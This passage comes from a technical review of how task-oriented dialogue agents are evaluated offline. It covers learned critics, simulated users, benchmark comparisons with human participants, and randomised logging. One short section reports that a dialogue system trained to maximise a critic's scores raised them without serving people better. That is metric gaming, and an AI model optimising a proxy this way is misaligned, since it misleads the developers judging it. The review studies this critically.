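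Ranking the best system first is still an advantage over the corpus success rate, whose worst mistake was ranking AuGPT last. But a random ordering of the four systems would also put the best one first one time in four.

The critic's margins of error are small, between 0.02 and 0.09 points, but they seem to reflect only the variation among test conversations for a single trained critic. If a second critic, trained from a different random start, gave AuGPT a value one point lower, AuGPT would fall behind LAVA+PLAS. Lubis and colleagues don't report testing a second critic.

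### Why the values are so close together

The critic's values are not success rates. Its value for the clerks is 52.68, but their success rate on the automatic check is 82.3%. The clerks' value should be the easiest to get right, because the critic can learn it from their own conversations. Discounting could explain the gap, since an average MultiWOZ conversation has six or seven agent turns, and a γ of about 0.92 would shrink 82.3% to roughly 52% over that many turns. Keeping the lowest of several predictions also reduces the values.

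But discounting of this size would shrink the 35.5-point spread only to about 23 points, so most of the collapse must have another cause. One clue comes from the conversation in which LAVA kept repeating a hotel's address, for which Lubis and colleagues print the critic's value for each of LAVA's replies. At the last turn, the recorded clerk has already booked the hotel and the restaurant, and LAVA only has to say goodbye. The true value of that goodbye is probably close to 1, because the conversation has succeeded and there is nothing left to discount, but the critic's value is 0.416.

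All the values in this conversation lie between 0.41 and 0.47. The critic's last layer converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and converts zero into 0.5. Values this close to 0.5 suggest that the critic learned little about how replies affect the outcome, although one conversation isn't enough to establish this.

Lubis and colleagues note that the values fall from 0.473 to 0.416 during the conversation, and take this as a sign that the critic penalises replies that don't fit. The conversation supports this only weakly, because the largest drop, from 0.446 to 0.421, comes when LAVA correctly gives the reference number that the tourist has just requested. The critic also can't detect that LAVA is repeating itself, because the critic's input contains the clerk's earlier replies instead of LAVA's.

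The corpus probably matters most. If nearly every recorded state leads to a good outcome, a critic can predict well by giving similar values to every state. The 35-point spread came from the paid users' conversations, in which a system's mistakes accumulated. An evaluator that always returns to the clerk's version of the conversation would miss most of that effect, even with a perfect network.

### What the ranking is worth

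A developer choosing between two agents only needs them ranked in the right order, and the order can be right even if the scale is compressed. In one check, Lubis and colleagues tested a version of HDSA that received the correct type of reply from the corpus instead of choosing it. This version should do better than standard HDSA, and its critic value was higher, at 49.89 against 49.00.

Training on the critic's values also improved a system on other measures. After training with a critic, a LAVA model's success rate with a simulated user rose from 31.9% to 39.4%, averaged over five runs. The critic's values therefore contained some information about success.

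However, the same training makes LAVA+PLAS a poor test of the critic as an evaluator. LAVA+PLAS learned to maximise the predictions of a critic of the same design, and it scored 2.81 points above LAVA without doing better with people. LAVA had earlier gained a high corpus success rate in the same way. A critic can help rank agents that never trained on it, but it loses much of its value once developers optimise for it.

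Evidence from other tasks is discouraging. Liu and colleagues tested fitted-Q evaluation, which trains a critic in much the same way, on the language-model agents they had used to test importance weighting. Its rank correlation with the agents' true performance averaged only 0.10. The correlation reached 0.82 on one household test but was zero or negative on four of the other five. Each figure comes from only five or ten versions of an agent. The logs came from other language models, which probably behave more like the evaluated agents than MultiWOZ's clerks do. Jiang and colleagues also tried to predict scores with such a critic, in one of their tests of ENIGMA's components, and the attempt failed completely.

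### Why critics overestimate unseen replies

Developers use critics more often to improve an agent than to evaluate one. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. In the common method of Q-learning, the training target assumes that the agent will choose the next reply with the highest value:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,\max_{a}\,Q(s_{t+1},a)\,\big]$$

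The highest of several estimates tends to be an overestimate. Suppose an agent can choose among ten replies that would each lead to success 70% of the time, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 85%, and the critic is then trained to predict this inflated value for the previous turn.

When an agent learns from live conversations, it can try a reply that the critic overrates, get a worse result than predicted, and so bring the critic's estimate down. An agent learning offline, from recorded conversations, can't try the reply, so nothing corrects the estimate. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on offline learning, describes the resulting loop, in which overestimates produce targets that are too high and the agent learns to favour the actions that the critic overrates.

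In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They then trained new bots on signs that users had enjoyed the conversation, such as laughter and positive sentiment. The bots chose one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000, so most possible choices never occurred in the data. With ordinary Q-learning and a reward for asking questions, the bot did little but ask questions, and produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?".

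They used two remedies that are still common. The first keeps the agent close to the data, in their case by penalising it for choosing words to which an ordinary language model assigns low probability. The second, pessimism, makes the critic give low values to unfamiliar replies. They did this by taking the lowest of several dropout predictions, as Lubis and colleagues later did for MultiWOZ. Eighty people then talked with the bots and gave the new method better ratings than an earlier offline method.

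Conservative Q-learning is a more direct form of pessimism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method lowers the values of actions outside the recordings and keeps those of recorded actions high. The developer sets the strength of this penalty. *RankQ* (2026) notes that the penalty biases the agent towards the behaviour in the data.

These remedies suit training better than evaluation. An agent that avoids unfamiliar replies may miss an improvement, but it is unlikely to do anything disastrous. An evaluation, however, has to estimate how good the unfamiliar replies are, and a pessimistic critic gives a low score to a helpful suggestion that no clerk ever made, much as it would to a blunder.

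Training a new agent to maximize a critic's estimates favors replies that the critic overestimates. Evaluating a fixed agent avoids this problem because the agent generates its replies without using the critic. With a human-human corpus, the estimates can still be too high, because most recorded replies preceded a success and the critic extrapolates from them to the agent's replies.

### Recent methods that learn from dialogue logs

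In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for an agent that persuades residents to leave during a wildfire. The agent's styles of persuasion draw on earlier recordings in which people played the operator and experimenters played the residents. On each turn the critic picks one of these styles and a language model writes the message, so the critic chooses from a short list instead of every possible sentence.

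The researchers used implicit Q-learning, which doesn't use the values of unrecorded choices during training. But the finished agent compares the values of all the styles, including unrecorded choices, and picks the highest. Each style comes from conversations with one resident, so the training data don't show how it would work with another. Restricting the choices did not provide this information.

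The agent persuaded 63% of simulated residents, while a plain language model that had learned nothing from the recordings persuaded 81%. When people played the residents, the agent's average success rate was 79% and the plain model's was 74%. In total, the agent succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the plain model in 42 of 54, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Other developers don't predict the long-term value of a reply. Wei and colleagues at Alibaba, who trained a medical agent on pharmacists' conversations, say one reason is that critics are unstable. A critic would need values for practically unlimited combinations of question and conversation. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) rewarded a program for replies close in meaning to the human agent's, regardless of how the customer reacted.

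*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai et al., 2025) trains a model to imitate logs of simulated conversations, weighting each one by its final score. On a corpus like AirDialogue, where 88.5% of conversations have a perfect score, nearly all the weights would be equal, and the method would amount to copying the human agents.

Copying human operators can teach a dialogue agent the wrong thing, as Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found at the company T-Tech in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They trained a support agent on 4,270 conversations between customers and human operators. They checked 8,680 factual claims from the operators' replies against the documents and customer records available to the agent, and could fully verify only 74.8%. Much of the rest depended on customer records that were incomplete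 or that the agent could not see.

They therefore scored each reply with a formula whose main part is

$$p\,(0.3+0.7\,c)$$

where p measures how well the agent's claims are supported by what it has looked up, and c is essentially the share of the operator's verified claims that it includes. A fully supported reply that includes half of those claims scores 0.65. The agent gets nothing for repeating a fact it can't check.

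In an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations per version, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the existing bot. Fewer of the new agent's customers contacted support again within 48 hours, so it was probably not just ending conversations early.

Stoianov and colleagues also tested whether resembling the operators predicts success. They trained another version with an additional reward for following the operators' typical answers. It matched those answers better than the final version did in 74.2% of the offline comparisons that weren't ties, but it closed fewer customer conversations without an operator (78.6%, compared with 84.4%). A critic trained on human conversations may also overrate humanlike replies, because it can estimate the value of a new reply only from its resemblance to replies that people gave.

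## Simulated users as a substitute for people

A developer can also let the agent hold whole conversations with a program that plays the customer. The program answers whatever the agent has just written, so there is no context mismatch, and the conversation can enter states that no recording contains. The developer doesn't need the probabilities of the human agents' replies. But the average score is a good estimate of the policy value only if the program reacts as real customers would.

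### Self-play

In self-play evaluation, developers build the customer from recordings:

1. They train a program to predict each message that a recorded customer wrote from the messages before it.
2. They give this program a goal, such as a flight to Washington on 12 August, and let it talk with the agent until the conversation ends.
3. They score the result, repeat the process with many goals and average the scores.

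Jiang and colleagues classify this as model-based off-policy evaluation, in which a program learns how the environment behaves and the target policy then acts in the learned environment. In the formula for policy value, μ and U describe the customer. Self-play replaces both with estimates:

$$\hat P_\pi(h)=\hat\mu(e_0)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat U(e_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factor π is exact because the agent itself writes the replies. All the error comes from the simulated customer's answers and adds up over the conversation. Suppose 2% of those answers take the conversation somewhere a real customer's would not. Ten agent replies have nine customer answers between them, so up to 18% of conversations could end differently, and the estimate could be off by up to 18 percentage points.

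In 2021, Jiang and colleagues thought that the methods of the time were far from able to imitate customers accurately, because a simulator has to compose sensible sentences from a huge vocabulary. Their experiment with 24 booking agents fits this view, since it was hard to rank the better agents using self-play.

### What a customer program learns from well-served customers

The 2% in this example has to hold in the states that the target agent reaches. With a human-human corpus, a developer can only measure how well the program predicts customers who were talking to people. A program that does this very well may still react unrealistically to an agent's mistake.

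Two made-up agents show the consequences. Like the agent in the flight example, the first sometimes skips the question about other requirements, and it offers a 6 a.m. flight in 20% of conversations. If half of those customers object, its policy value is 0.95. The second agent always finds the right flight, but it asks for the travel date three times in 30% of conversations. If a fifth of the customers asked a third time hang up, and those conversations score 0, its policy value is 0.94.

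A simulated user trained on AirDialogue has learned from customers who rarely reject the first flight offered and never hang up. It will probably accept an early flight, and it will repeat the date as often as the agent asks.

| | Agent that skips a question | Agent that repeats a question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy value with real customers | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Self-play with a customer who never objects or leaves | 0.90 | 1.00 |

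Self-play underrates the first agent, because a real customer would have objected and saved the booking, and overrates the second, because a real customer would have lost patience and ended the call. The developer would strongly prefer the second agent, although the two are about equally good.

A simulated customer writes a fluent message in any state, however little that state resembles its training data, so the developer can't tell from its output that relevant data are missing. With importance weighting, an average weight of 0.60, well below the expected 1, is at least a hint that some conversations are missing.

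### Language models that play the customer

Many current benchmarks, including τ-bench, use a general language model as the customer. The developer writes a prompt with the customer's goal and the facts she knows, and the model generates the rest. This method needs no recordings of customers, so gaps in a human-human corpus don't directly affect it. The model was also trained on a great deal of other text, including some by annoyed people.

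Language models can now write sensible sentences as simulated users. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they also behave like people. They had 31 models play the customers in the same 165 τ-bench tasks that their 451 participants had worked through, with the same agent. The table compares people with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that many benchmarks have used as the customer.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
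|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, the simulated customers politely tried another approach, while people were more likely to blame the agent.

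Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover behaviour, namely style, the amount of information per message, clarification and reactions to errors. For a feature that occurs at rate M among simulated customers and H among people, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

so GPT-4o's politeness earns about 48. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real customers gave the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people who did the same tasks scored 92.7 against each other.

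The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and with some it reached 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated customers volunteer the facts, cooperate through errors and rarely show impatience. Four smaller models that other researchers had trained to imitate people brought the agent's success rate below 63.6%, apparently because they followed the task poorly. One of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

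A high index doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. With GPT-4o as the customer, the gap was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people, although GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for style. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a larger gap, 11.9 points. A developer who wants to know the policy value should pay more attention to this gap than to the index.

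The part of the index that covers reactions to errors also measures them less directly than its name suggests. It counts emotional or accusatory words in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. It can show that simulated customers complain less overall, but not how they respond when the agent books a flight for the wrong day.

Better instructions did not easily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt for GPT-5 mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more like those of people, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

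### Where simulated customers mislead

An average can look right while the results for individual tasks are wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench to study this. They had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times per task, and picked three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the same tasks with the same agent. To compare the two, they used the weighted average gap

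$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|\,s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\,\big|$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the success rate at difficulty level i and w<sub>i</sub> is the share of human conversations at that level.

Because of how the tasks were chosen, the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, only 4.8 points lower, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The average gap across levels of simulated success was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of participants on tasks where it never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

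The first of these differences comes partly from the method. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row 33% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were merely hard. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although each level has only three tasks.

The gap also depended on who the customers were. Seshadri and colleagues divided the American participants by the dialect they reported speaking.

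| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Among people aged 55 and over, the difference in success rates between the two groups grew to about 19 points. A simulation with only one kind of customer can't reveal such a difference or give the developer a reason to look for one.

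Changing the model that plays the customer can also change the result. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone caused 40.0%. With people playing the customer, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the ambiguity and misunderstandings that people bring to a conversation. Role-play may also contribute, because participants can misread the instructions that say what they are supposed to want, while real customers know what they want. Some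 of the gap between simulated and human customers in both studies may therefore come from mistakes that real customers would not make.

### A good shop assistant and a bad one

Neither study tested what happens when a simulator has learned from one kind of agent and then meets a much worse one. In *ConvApparel*, a Google study, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with conversations about buying clothes. They paid 897 people to shop with an automated assistant and collected 4,146 conversations with 14,736 turns. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one.

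The good assistant had instructions to be helpful and a search tool that worked well. The bad one had instructions to be unhelpful and confusing, for instance by subtly misinterpreting keywords and dwelling on irrelevant trivia, and its search tool used only part of the information about each product. After each conversation, the participants reviewed it and reported how they had felt at every turn. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one. People also accepted fewer of the bad assistant's recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

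The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models:

- **Prompted.** The model received a goal and general instructions, such as to leave if it felt too annoyed and that real users are usually not wordy.
- **Example-based.** Before each message, a program found the three recorded conversations most similar to the present one and added them to the prompt.
- **Fine-tuned.** The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reproduce each message that a recorded shopper had written, which is the training step of self-play applied to a much larger model.

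In the main test, the example-based and fine-tuned shoppers learned only from conversations with the good assistant and then talked with the bad one. Like the real shoppers, both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations with the bad assistant. Their behavior was closer to that of the real shoppers than the prompted version's was. In the reverse test, the example-based shopper learned only from conversations with the bad assistant and adapted realistically to the good one.

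This is the best evidence so far that a simulator can react plausibly to failures that are rare in its data. However, the recordings were of people talking to an automated assistant, whereas a corpus like AirDialogue contains only people talking to each other. Even the good assistant sometimes frustrated people, so the simulators could learn from some reactions to a machine's faults without any data from the bad assistant. A developer who has only human-human recordings lacks those reactions, and *ConvApparel* doesn't show how much that matters.

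The test also covers only one kind of bad assistant. Meshi and colleagues note that they didn't try one that repeats itself or consistently misunderstands, which are common faults in booking agents. An agent that wrongly cancels a customer's ticket causes a more serious problem than one that gives a shopper odd recommendations, since the shopper can simply ask for something else.

A language model scored the simulated shoppers' frustration by reading their conversations. For real shoppers, such scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. People who read the same conversations did no better, at 0.12, though they mostly agreed with the model. Frustration is hard to judge from a conversation, so a simulator can match its visible signs without matching the point at which a real shopper would leave.

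The simulated shoppers were also easy to tell from real ones. The researchers trained a classifier on the human conversations and 3,549 simulated ones, and it identified 99% of new conversations correctly. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being human. A much simpler classifier that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so much of the difference lies in vocabulary.

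For evaluation, a simulator's wording matters less than what it asks for and rejects, since those choices determine whether an agent finds the right shoes. A simulator can get them right in words that no person would choose. But simulated shoppers also behaved differently from people. Most of the measured features, such as message length and rejection rate, had statistically different distributions in simulated and human conversations, while two separate groups of people could not be told apart.

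### Missing and invented kinds of users

An agent that serves the average customer well may still fail with terse or stubborn ones, so a simulator also has to reproduce how much customers vary. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured this variation for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 real chats with an assistant about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had the simulators pursue the same goals.

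A language model then described how the user had behaved in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real users in group c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

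$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two populations have the same mix of behaviour. It rises when a simulator leaves out something real users do or does something they don't.

For coding, two samples of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.466, though a small model trained on real users' messages came closer, at 0.411. That model's training data overlapped with the test data, so 0.411 may understate its difference from real users.

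Simulated users look more useful for finding failures than their overall results suggest. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at reproducing users who reject a proposed solution, ask for an alternative or point out an error. It mostly missed curt, businesslike users who give orders, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users seldom write. Training a model to be a good assistant may contribute to these differences. In a small experiment on writing, a model trained only to predict text was closer to real users than the same model after further training.

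Mixing simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues randomly chose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. But many simulators behaved alike, and 30% of comparisons showed a divergence below 0.10. An agent's success with five of them may therefore be little more informative than its success with one.

### Ranking agents with simulated users

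An inflated success rate does little harm if the simulator still ranks agents correctly. The τ-bench comparisons of simulated users with people don't show whether it does, because each used one main agent.

The 2022 user trial by Lubis and colleagues compared four MultiWOZ systems. The researchers also had each system hold 1,000 conversations with a simulated tourist from the ConvLab-2 toolkit, which uses hand-written rules to decide what the tourist says next and templates to word it.

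| System | Success with simulated tourist | Success with people | Average turns with simulated tourist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 83.3% | 90.75% | 14.5 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 45.3% | 63.0% | 23.5 |
| LAVA | 40.0% | 63.25% | 26.6 |
| HDSA | 25.9% | 55.25% | 31.3 |

The correlation between the two success rates is 0.99. With four systems, two unrelated scores would correlate this strongly about one time in a hundred. Without AuGPT, the correlation is still 0.96, whereas the critic's falls from 0.755 to 0.46. The two rates disagree only on how LAVA+PLAS compares with LAVA. People found these two systems equally successful.

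The rates themselves were far too low with the simulated tourist, 7 points below the result with people for AuGPT and 29 points below for HDSA. A rule-based simulator can handle only the replies its designers planned for, while a person can make sense of a clumsy one. So a simulator can make the task harder than people would, the opposite of the "easy mode" on τ-bench.

Simulated users can reveal problems that recordings miss. LAVA scored 94.8% within the recorded conversations, but when a simulated tourist responded to its actual replies, its conversations took almost twice as many turns as AuGPT's, and most of them failed.

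Someone has to write such rules for every new task, which Lubis and colleagues name as the main drawback. The four systems also differed greatly in quality. Agents that differ by two or three points are much harder to rank, and a bias towards one of them could easily determine which ranks higher.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of bias in November, in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. (This is Hengguang Zhou, not the Xuhui Zhou who led the 451-person study.) They damaged a simulator in ten ways to see which existing tests of simulators would detect the damage. For example, they told the simulated user to favour one agent, to approve visibly broken work, or to pursue a different goal from the real user's.

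One study applied four published sets of tests to simulated users with ten different faults, and counted a fault as detected if any measure in a set reliably fell. Three of the sets detected six, five and six of the faults. The fourth, the behavioural index from the 451-person study, detected none. No set detected the simulated user who favoured one agent, although that fault directly changes the ranking of agents. One set gave higher scores to simulated users who approved broken work than to sound ones in about 99% of comparisons.

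Their own set of measures detected all ten, but this is less impressive because the same team designed both the faults and the measures. The measures were also poor at telling individual faulty conversations from sound ones. A threshold that let through 5% of the conversations with faults in the user's goal, requirements or character kept only 10% of the sound ones.

The faults also occur when nobody adds them deliberately. In one real session, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. Two agents then repeated the task with the same simulated user. One made both images, while the other only wrote instructions for making them in another program. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback didn't distinguish success from failure.

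They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. They ranked nine agents by each simulator's feedback and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real users' ranking.

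A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 resembled real users more closely, both as a group and individually, but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly. As with the index on τ-bench, the more lifelike simulator was not more accurate. These figures may be too high, because the same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users. If the model tends to label feedback on one agent too favourably, the error would appear in both rankings and make them look more alike.

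### A learned environment without a person in it

The idea behind self-play also works for environments other than customers. Liu and colleagues showed in June 2026 that importance weighting and critics fail on language-model agents. They developed a simulator to replace these methods and train it on recorded attempts at a task.

A simulator that writes its response one word at a time can make an early mistake that spoils the rest of the response. One simulator instead uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps until the numbers represent the whole response. Another component converts them into a form the agent can read. The agent then chooses an action, and the cycle repeats until the simulator predicts that the task is over. Errors can still carry over from one response to the next.

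The method was tested on answering questions from documents, science experiments in a text game, household tasks and web shopping. In six comparisons, the average rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.82, and the lowest was 0.67. The best of the older methods averaged 0.48. As with the critic's results on these tasks, each correlation comes from only five or ten versions of an agent. Distinguishing an agent that acts at random half the time from one that never does is also easier than distinguishing two good agents. Like the simulated tourist, the method ranks agents but doesn't give accurate absolute scores.

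None of these tasks involves a person. A web page responds to a click in much the same way every time, while two customers may react quite differently to the same offer. The method also steers each simulated response towards ones that make the new agent's later actions more probable. Without this steering, the correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30. But the steering would be hard to justify for dialogue, because a customer's answer depends on what the agent has said, not on what the agent is likely to say next.

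The steering arises because Liu and colleagues treat the probabilities of the recorded agent's actions as unknown and leave them out. Including them would cancel the steering term, just as the customer's factors cancel in importance weighting. They regard the omission as useful because it keeps the simulation close to the recorded data. With a corpus like AirDialogue, the simulated customer would then behave like people served by a competent clerk, even when the agent under evaluation was doing badly.

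### Using simulators together with people

Simulated customers are cheap and their tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can try many versions of an agent before involving people. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the 451-person study, recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area of the service. The developer can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. They also advise improving the simulator on one set of human conversations and testing it on another, because a simulator will match the conversations it was tuned on better than it matches new customers.

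Liu and colleagues suggest reserving live tests for the agents that rank highest or that the simulator can't separate. This would not be enough for the two made-up booking agents. Self-play put them ten points apart, so they would not seem closely matched, and only testing both with people would show that the gap isn't real.

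## Collecting conversations in which agents fail

Offline evaluation works best with recordings of automated agents that made the same kinds of mistakes as the target agent, and of the customers' responses. Each recording should also include the final score, everything the agent could see, and the probability with which it chose each reply. Developers can get such recordings in several ways, which differ in how much human time they take and how many bad conversations they cause.

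### Logs of earlier agents

A company that already runs an automated agent collects recordings of the agent's failures at no extra cost. Logs of several agents are more useful than logs of one, because if an agent always does the same thing in the same state, its logs don't show what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The Communicator programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced logs of this kind. Eight research systems talked with people who wanted to book flights, and sometimes hotels or hire cars. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues report in *DARPA Communicator* that the 2001 round took six months and produced 1,242 conversations. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets*, Henderson, Lemon and Georgila (2008) count 1,683 conversations in their version of the 2001 data.

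| | AirDialogue | Communicator, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | People | Eight programs |
| Conversations | 402,038 | 1,683 |
| Average length | About 14 turns | About 47 turns |
| Channel | Typed | Spoken |
| Customer messages with speech recognition errors | None | About a third |

Communicator is tiny compared with AirDialogue, but the system often misheard its users. They rejected confirmations and gave new values for details the system had already filled in, which AirDialogue's customers seldom needed to do.

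Customers also talk differently to a program. Doran, Aberdeen and colleagues studied air-travel conversations of the same period in *Comparing Several Aspects of Human-Computer and Human-Human Dialogues*. Williams and Young summarise the figures in *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* (ASR is automatic speech recognition). Customers used 7.2 words per turn with a human agent and 2.8–4.8 with a program. Programs led the conversation in about 90% of turns, while human agents and customers shared the lead about equally.

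Henderson and colleagues tried to learn a better booking agent from the Communicator logs alone. Agents earned points for obtaining and confirming each of four details (two cities, a date and a time) and lost one point per action, for a maximum score of 197. The agents talked to simulated users trained on a separate part of the logs.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated reward scored 34.9. It rarely did what the eight original systems had done, so it soon reached states for which the logs had no data. It kept asking for details the user had already given. It also took closing actions at the start of a call, perhaps because the original systems took them only in calls that were going well. An agent that imitated the systems' most common choices scored 138.3. The original systems averaged 127.1 when the researchers ended their calls at the same point, after the first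 flight offer.

The best learned agent scored 140.3. It chose the action a with the highest value of

$$S(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-u\big)$$

where S is the estimated probability that one of the original systems would take that action in state s, Q is the estimated reward, and u is a low reward assumed for states outside the data. If u is 0, a common action with a probability of 0.6 and an estimated reward of 100 gets 60, and a rare one with a probability of 0.01 and an estimated reward of 150 gets 1.5. The formula keeps the agent close to the logs, and about three quarters of its choices matched those of the imitator.

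The researchers later adapted this agent to give tourist information and tested it with people. The testers thought it had completed their task in 81.8% of cases, compared with 67.6% for a hand-written system. Logs of eight error-prone programs were therefore enough to improve an agent that behaved similarly to those programs, but not to predict how an agent that behaved differently would perform.

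### Random choices with known probabilities

Researchers can also make an agent vary its behaviour. NJFun, a telephone guide to New Jersey, had two options in each of 42 dialogue states, such as confirming the name of a town or moving on. Singh and colleagues had it pick either option with equal probability, so they knew the probability of every recorded choice. In 311 conversations with 54 AT&T employees, it opened with a broad greeting 155 times and a narrow one 156 times.

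The researchers used this log to estimate how often each choice led to each next state, then calculated the best choice in every state. They tested the resulting policy in 124 conversations with 21 other employees. The share of completed tasks rose from 52% to 64%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Completion fell from 66% to 55% on each person's first two tasks, possibly by chance, but rose from 46% to 69% on later ones.

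The NJFun log also leaves little random data for evaluating any one policy. A conversation counts directly as evidence about a policy only if every random choice in it matched that policy. With five choices, this happens in one conversation out of 32, or about ten out of 311. The six policies that Singh and colleagues checked matched between 5 and 15 conversations each.

Of the 12 conversations that matched the learned policy, 10 had completed the task, for an estimated success rate of 83%. The live rate was 64%. Chance could explain the gap, since a rate measured on 12 conversations has a margin of error of about 21 points. But the method is also biased upward in two ways. The researchers had picked this policy because it did well in the same 311 conversations. They also described a plain average over the matches as unbiased, which is true only if every conversation has the same number of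 random choices. A conversation with four choices matches a policy one time in 16 and a conversation with six choices one time in 64, so smooth conversations, which need fewer choices, count for too much. Multiplying each score by its importance weight, 2<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of random choices, would correct this overweighting.

Random choices can also make recordings much more informative. In the example of the skipped confirmation, the recorded agents skip it in 1% of conversations and the target agent skips it in 40%. Suppose the recorded agent is now a program that the developer can make skip the confirmation more often. Each additional skip lowers that conversation's chance of a correct booking from 98% to 30%. The table shows how many recorded conversations would be as informative as 1,000 live ones with the target agent, assuming the best possible unbiased method.

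| Policy that talks with customers | Conversations needed | Extra failed bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Skips in 1% of conversations | 16,300 | 0 |
| Skips in 2% | 8,200 | About 55 |
| Skips in 5% | 3,300 | About 90 |
| Skips in 10% | 1,700 | About 100 |
| Target agent itself (40%) | 1,000 | About 265 |

Randomised logging needs more conversations than a live test but harms fewer customers, and developers can reuse the log to evaluate other agents that skip the confirmation at different rates. This works when the developer randomises only a few types of choice, such as whether to confirm. Randomising every sentence would make the weights extreme again.

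### A person in the agent's place, with errors added

Stuttle, Williams and Young, in *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*, looked for data that avoid the faults of both human and automated agents. A program with a fixed policy never tries alternatives, and one that acts completely at random produces nonsense. People make sensible and varied choices, but they hear almost everything correctly. The researchers therefore kept a person in the agent's role and added the hearing problems of a machine:

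1. The user speaks, believing that a speech recogniser is listening.
2. A hidden typist writes down the words.
3. A program replaces some of them with similar-sounding words, at a rate the researchers choose.
4. The person playing the agent reads the altered text on a screen and answers aloud.

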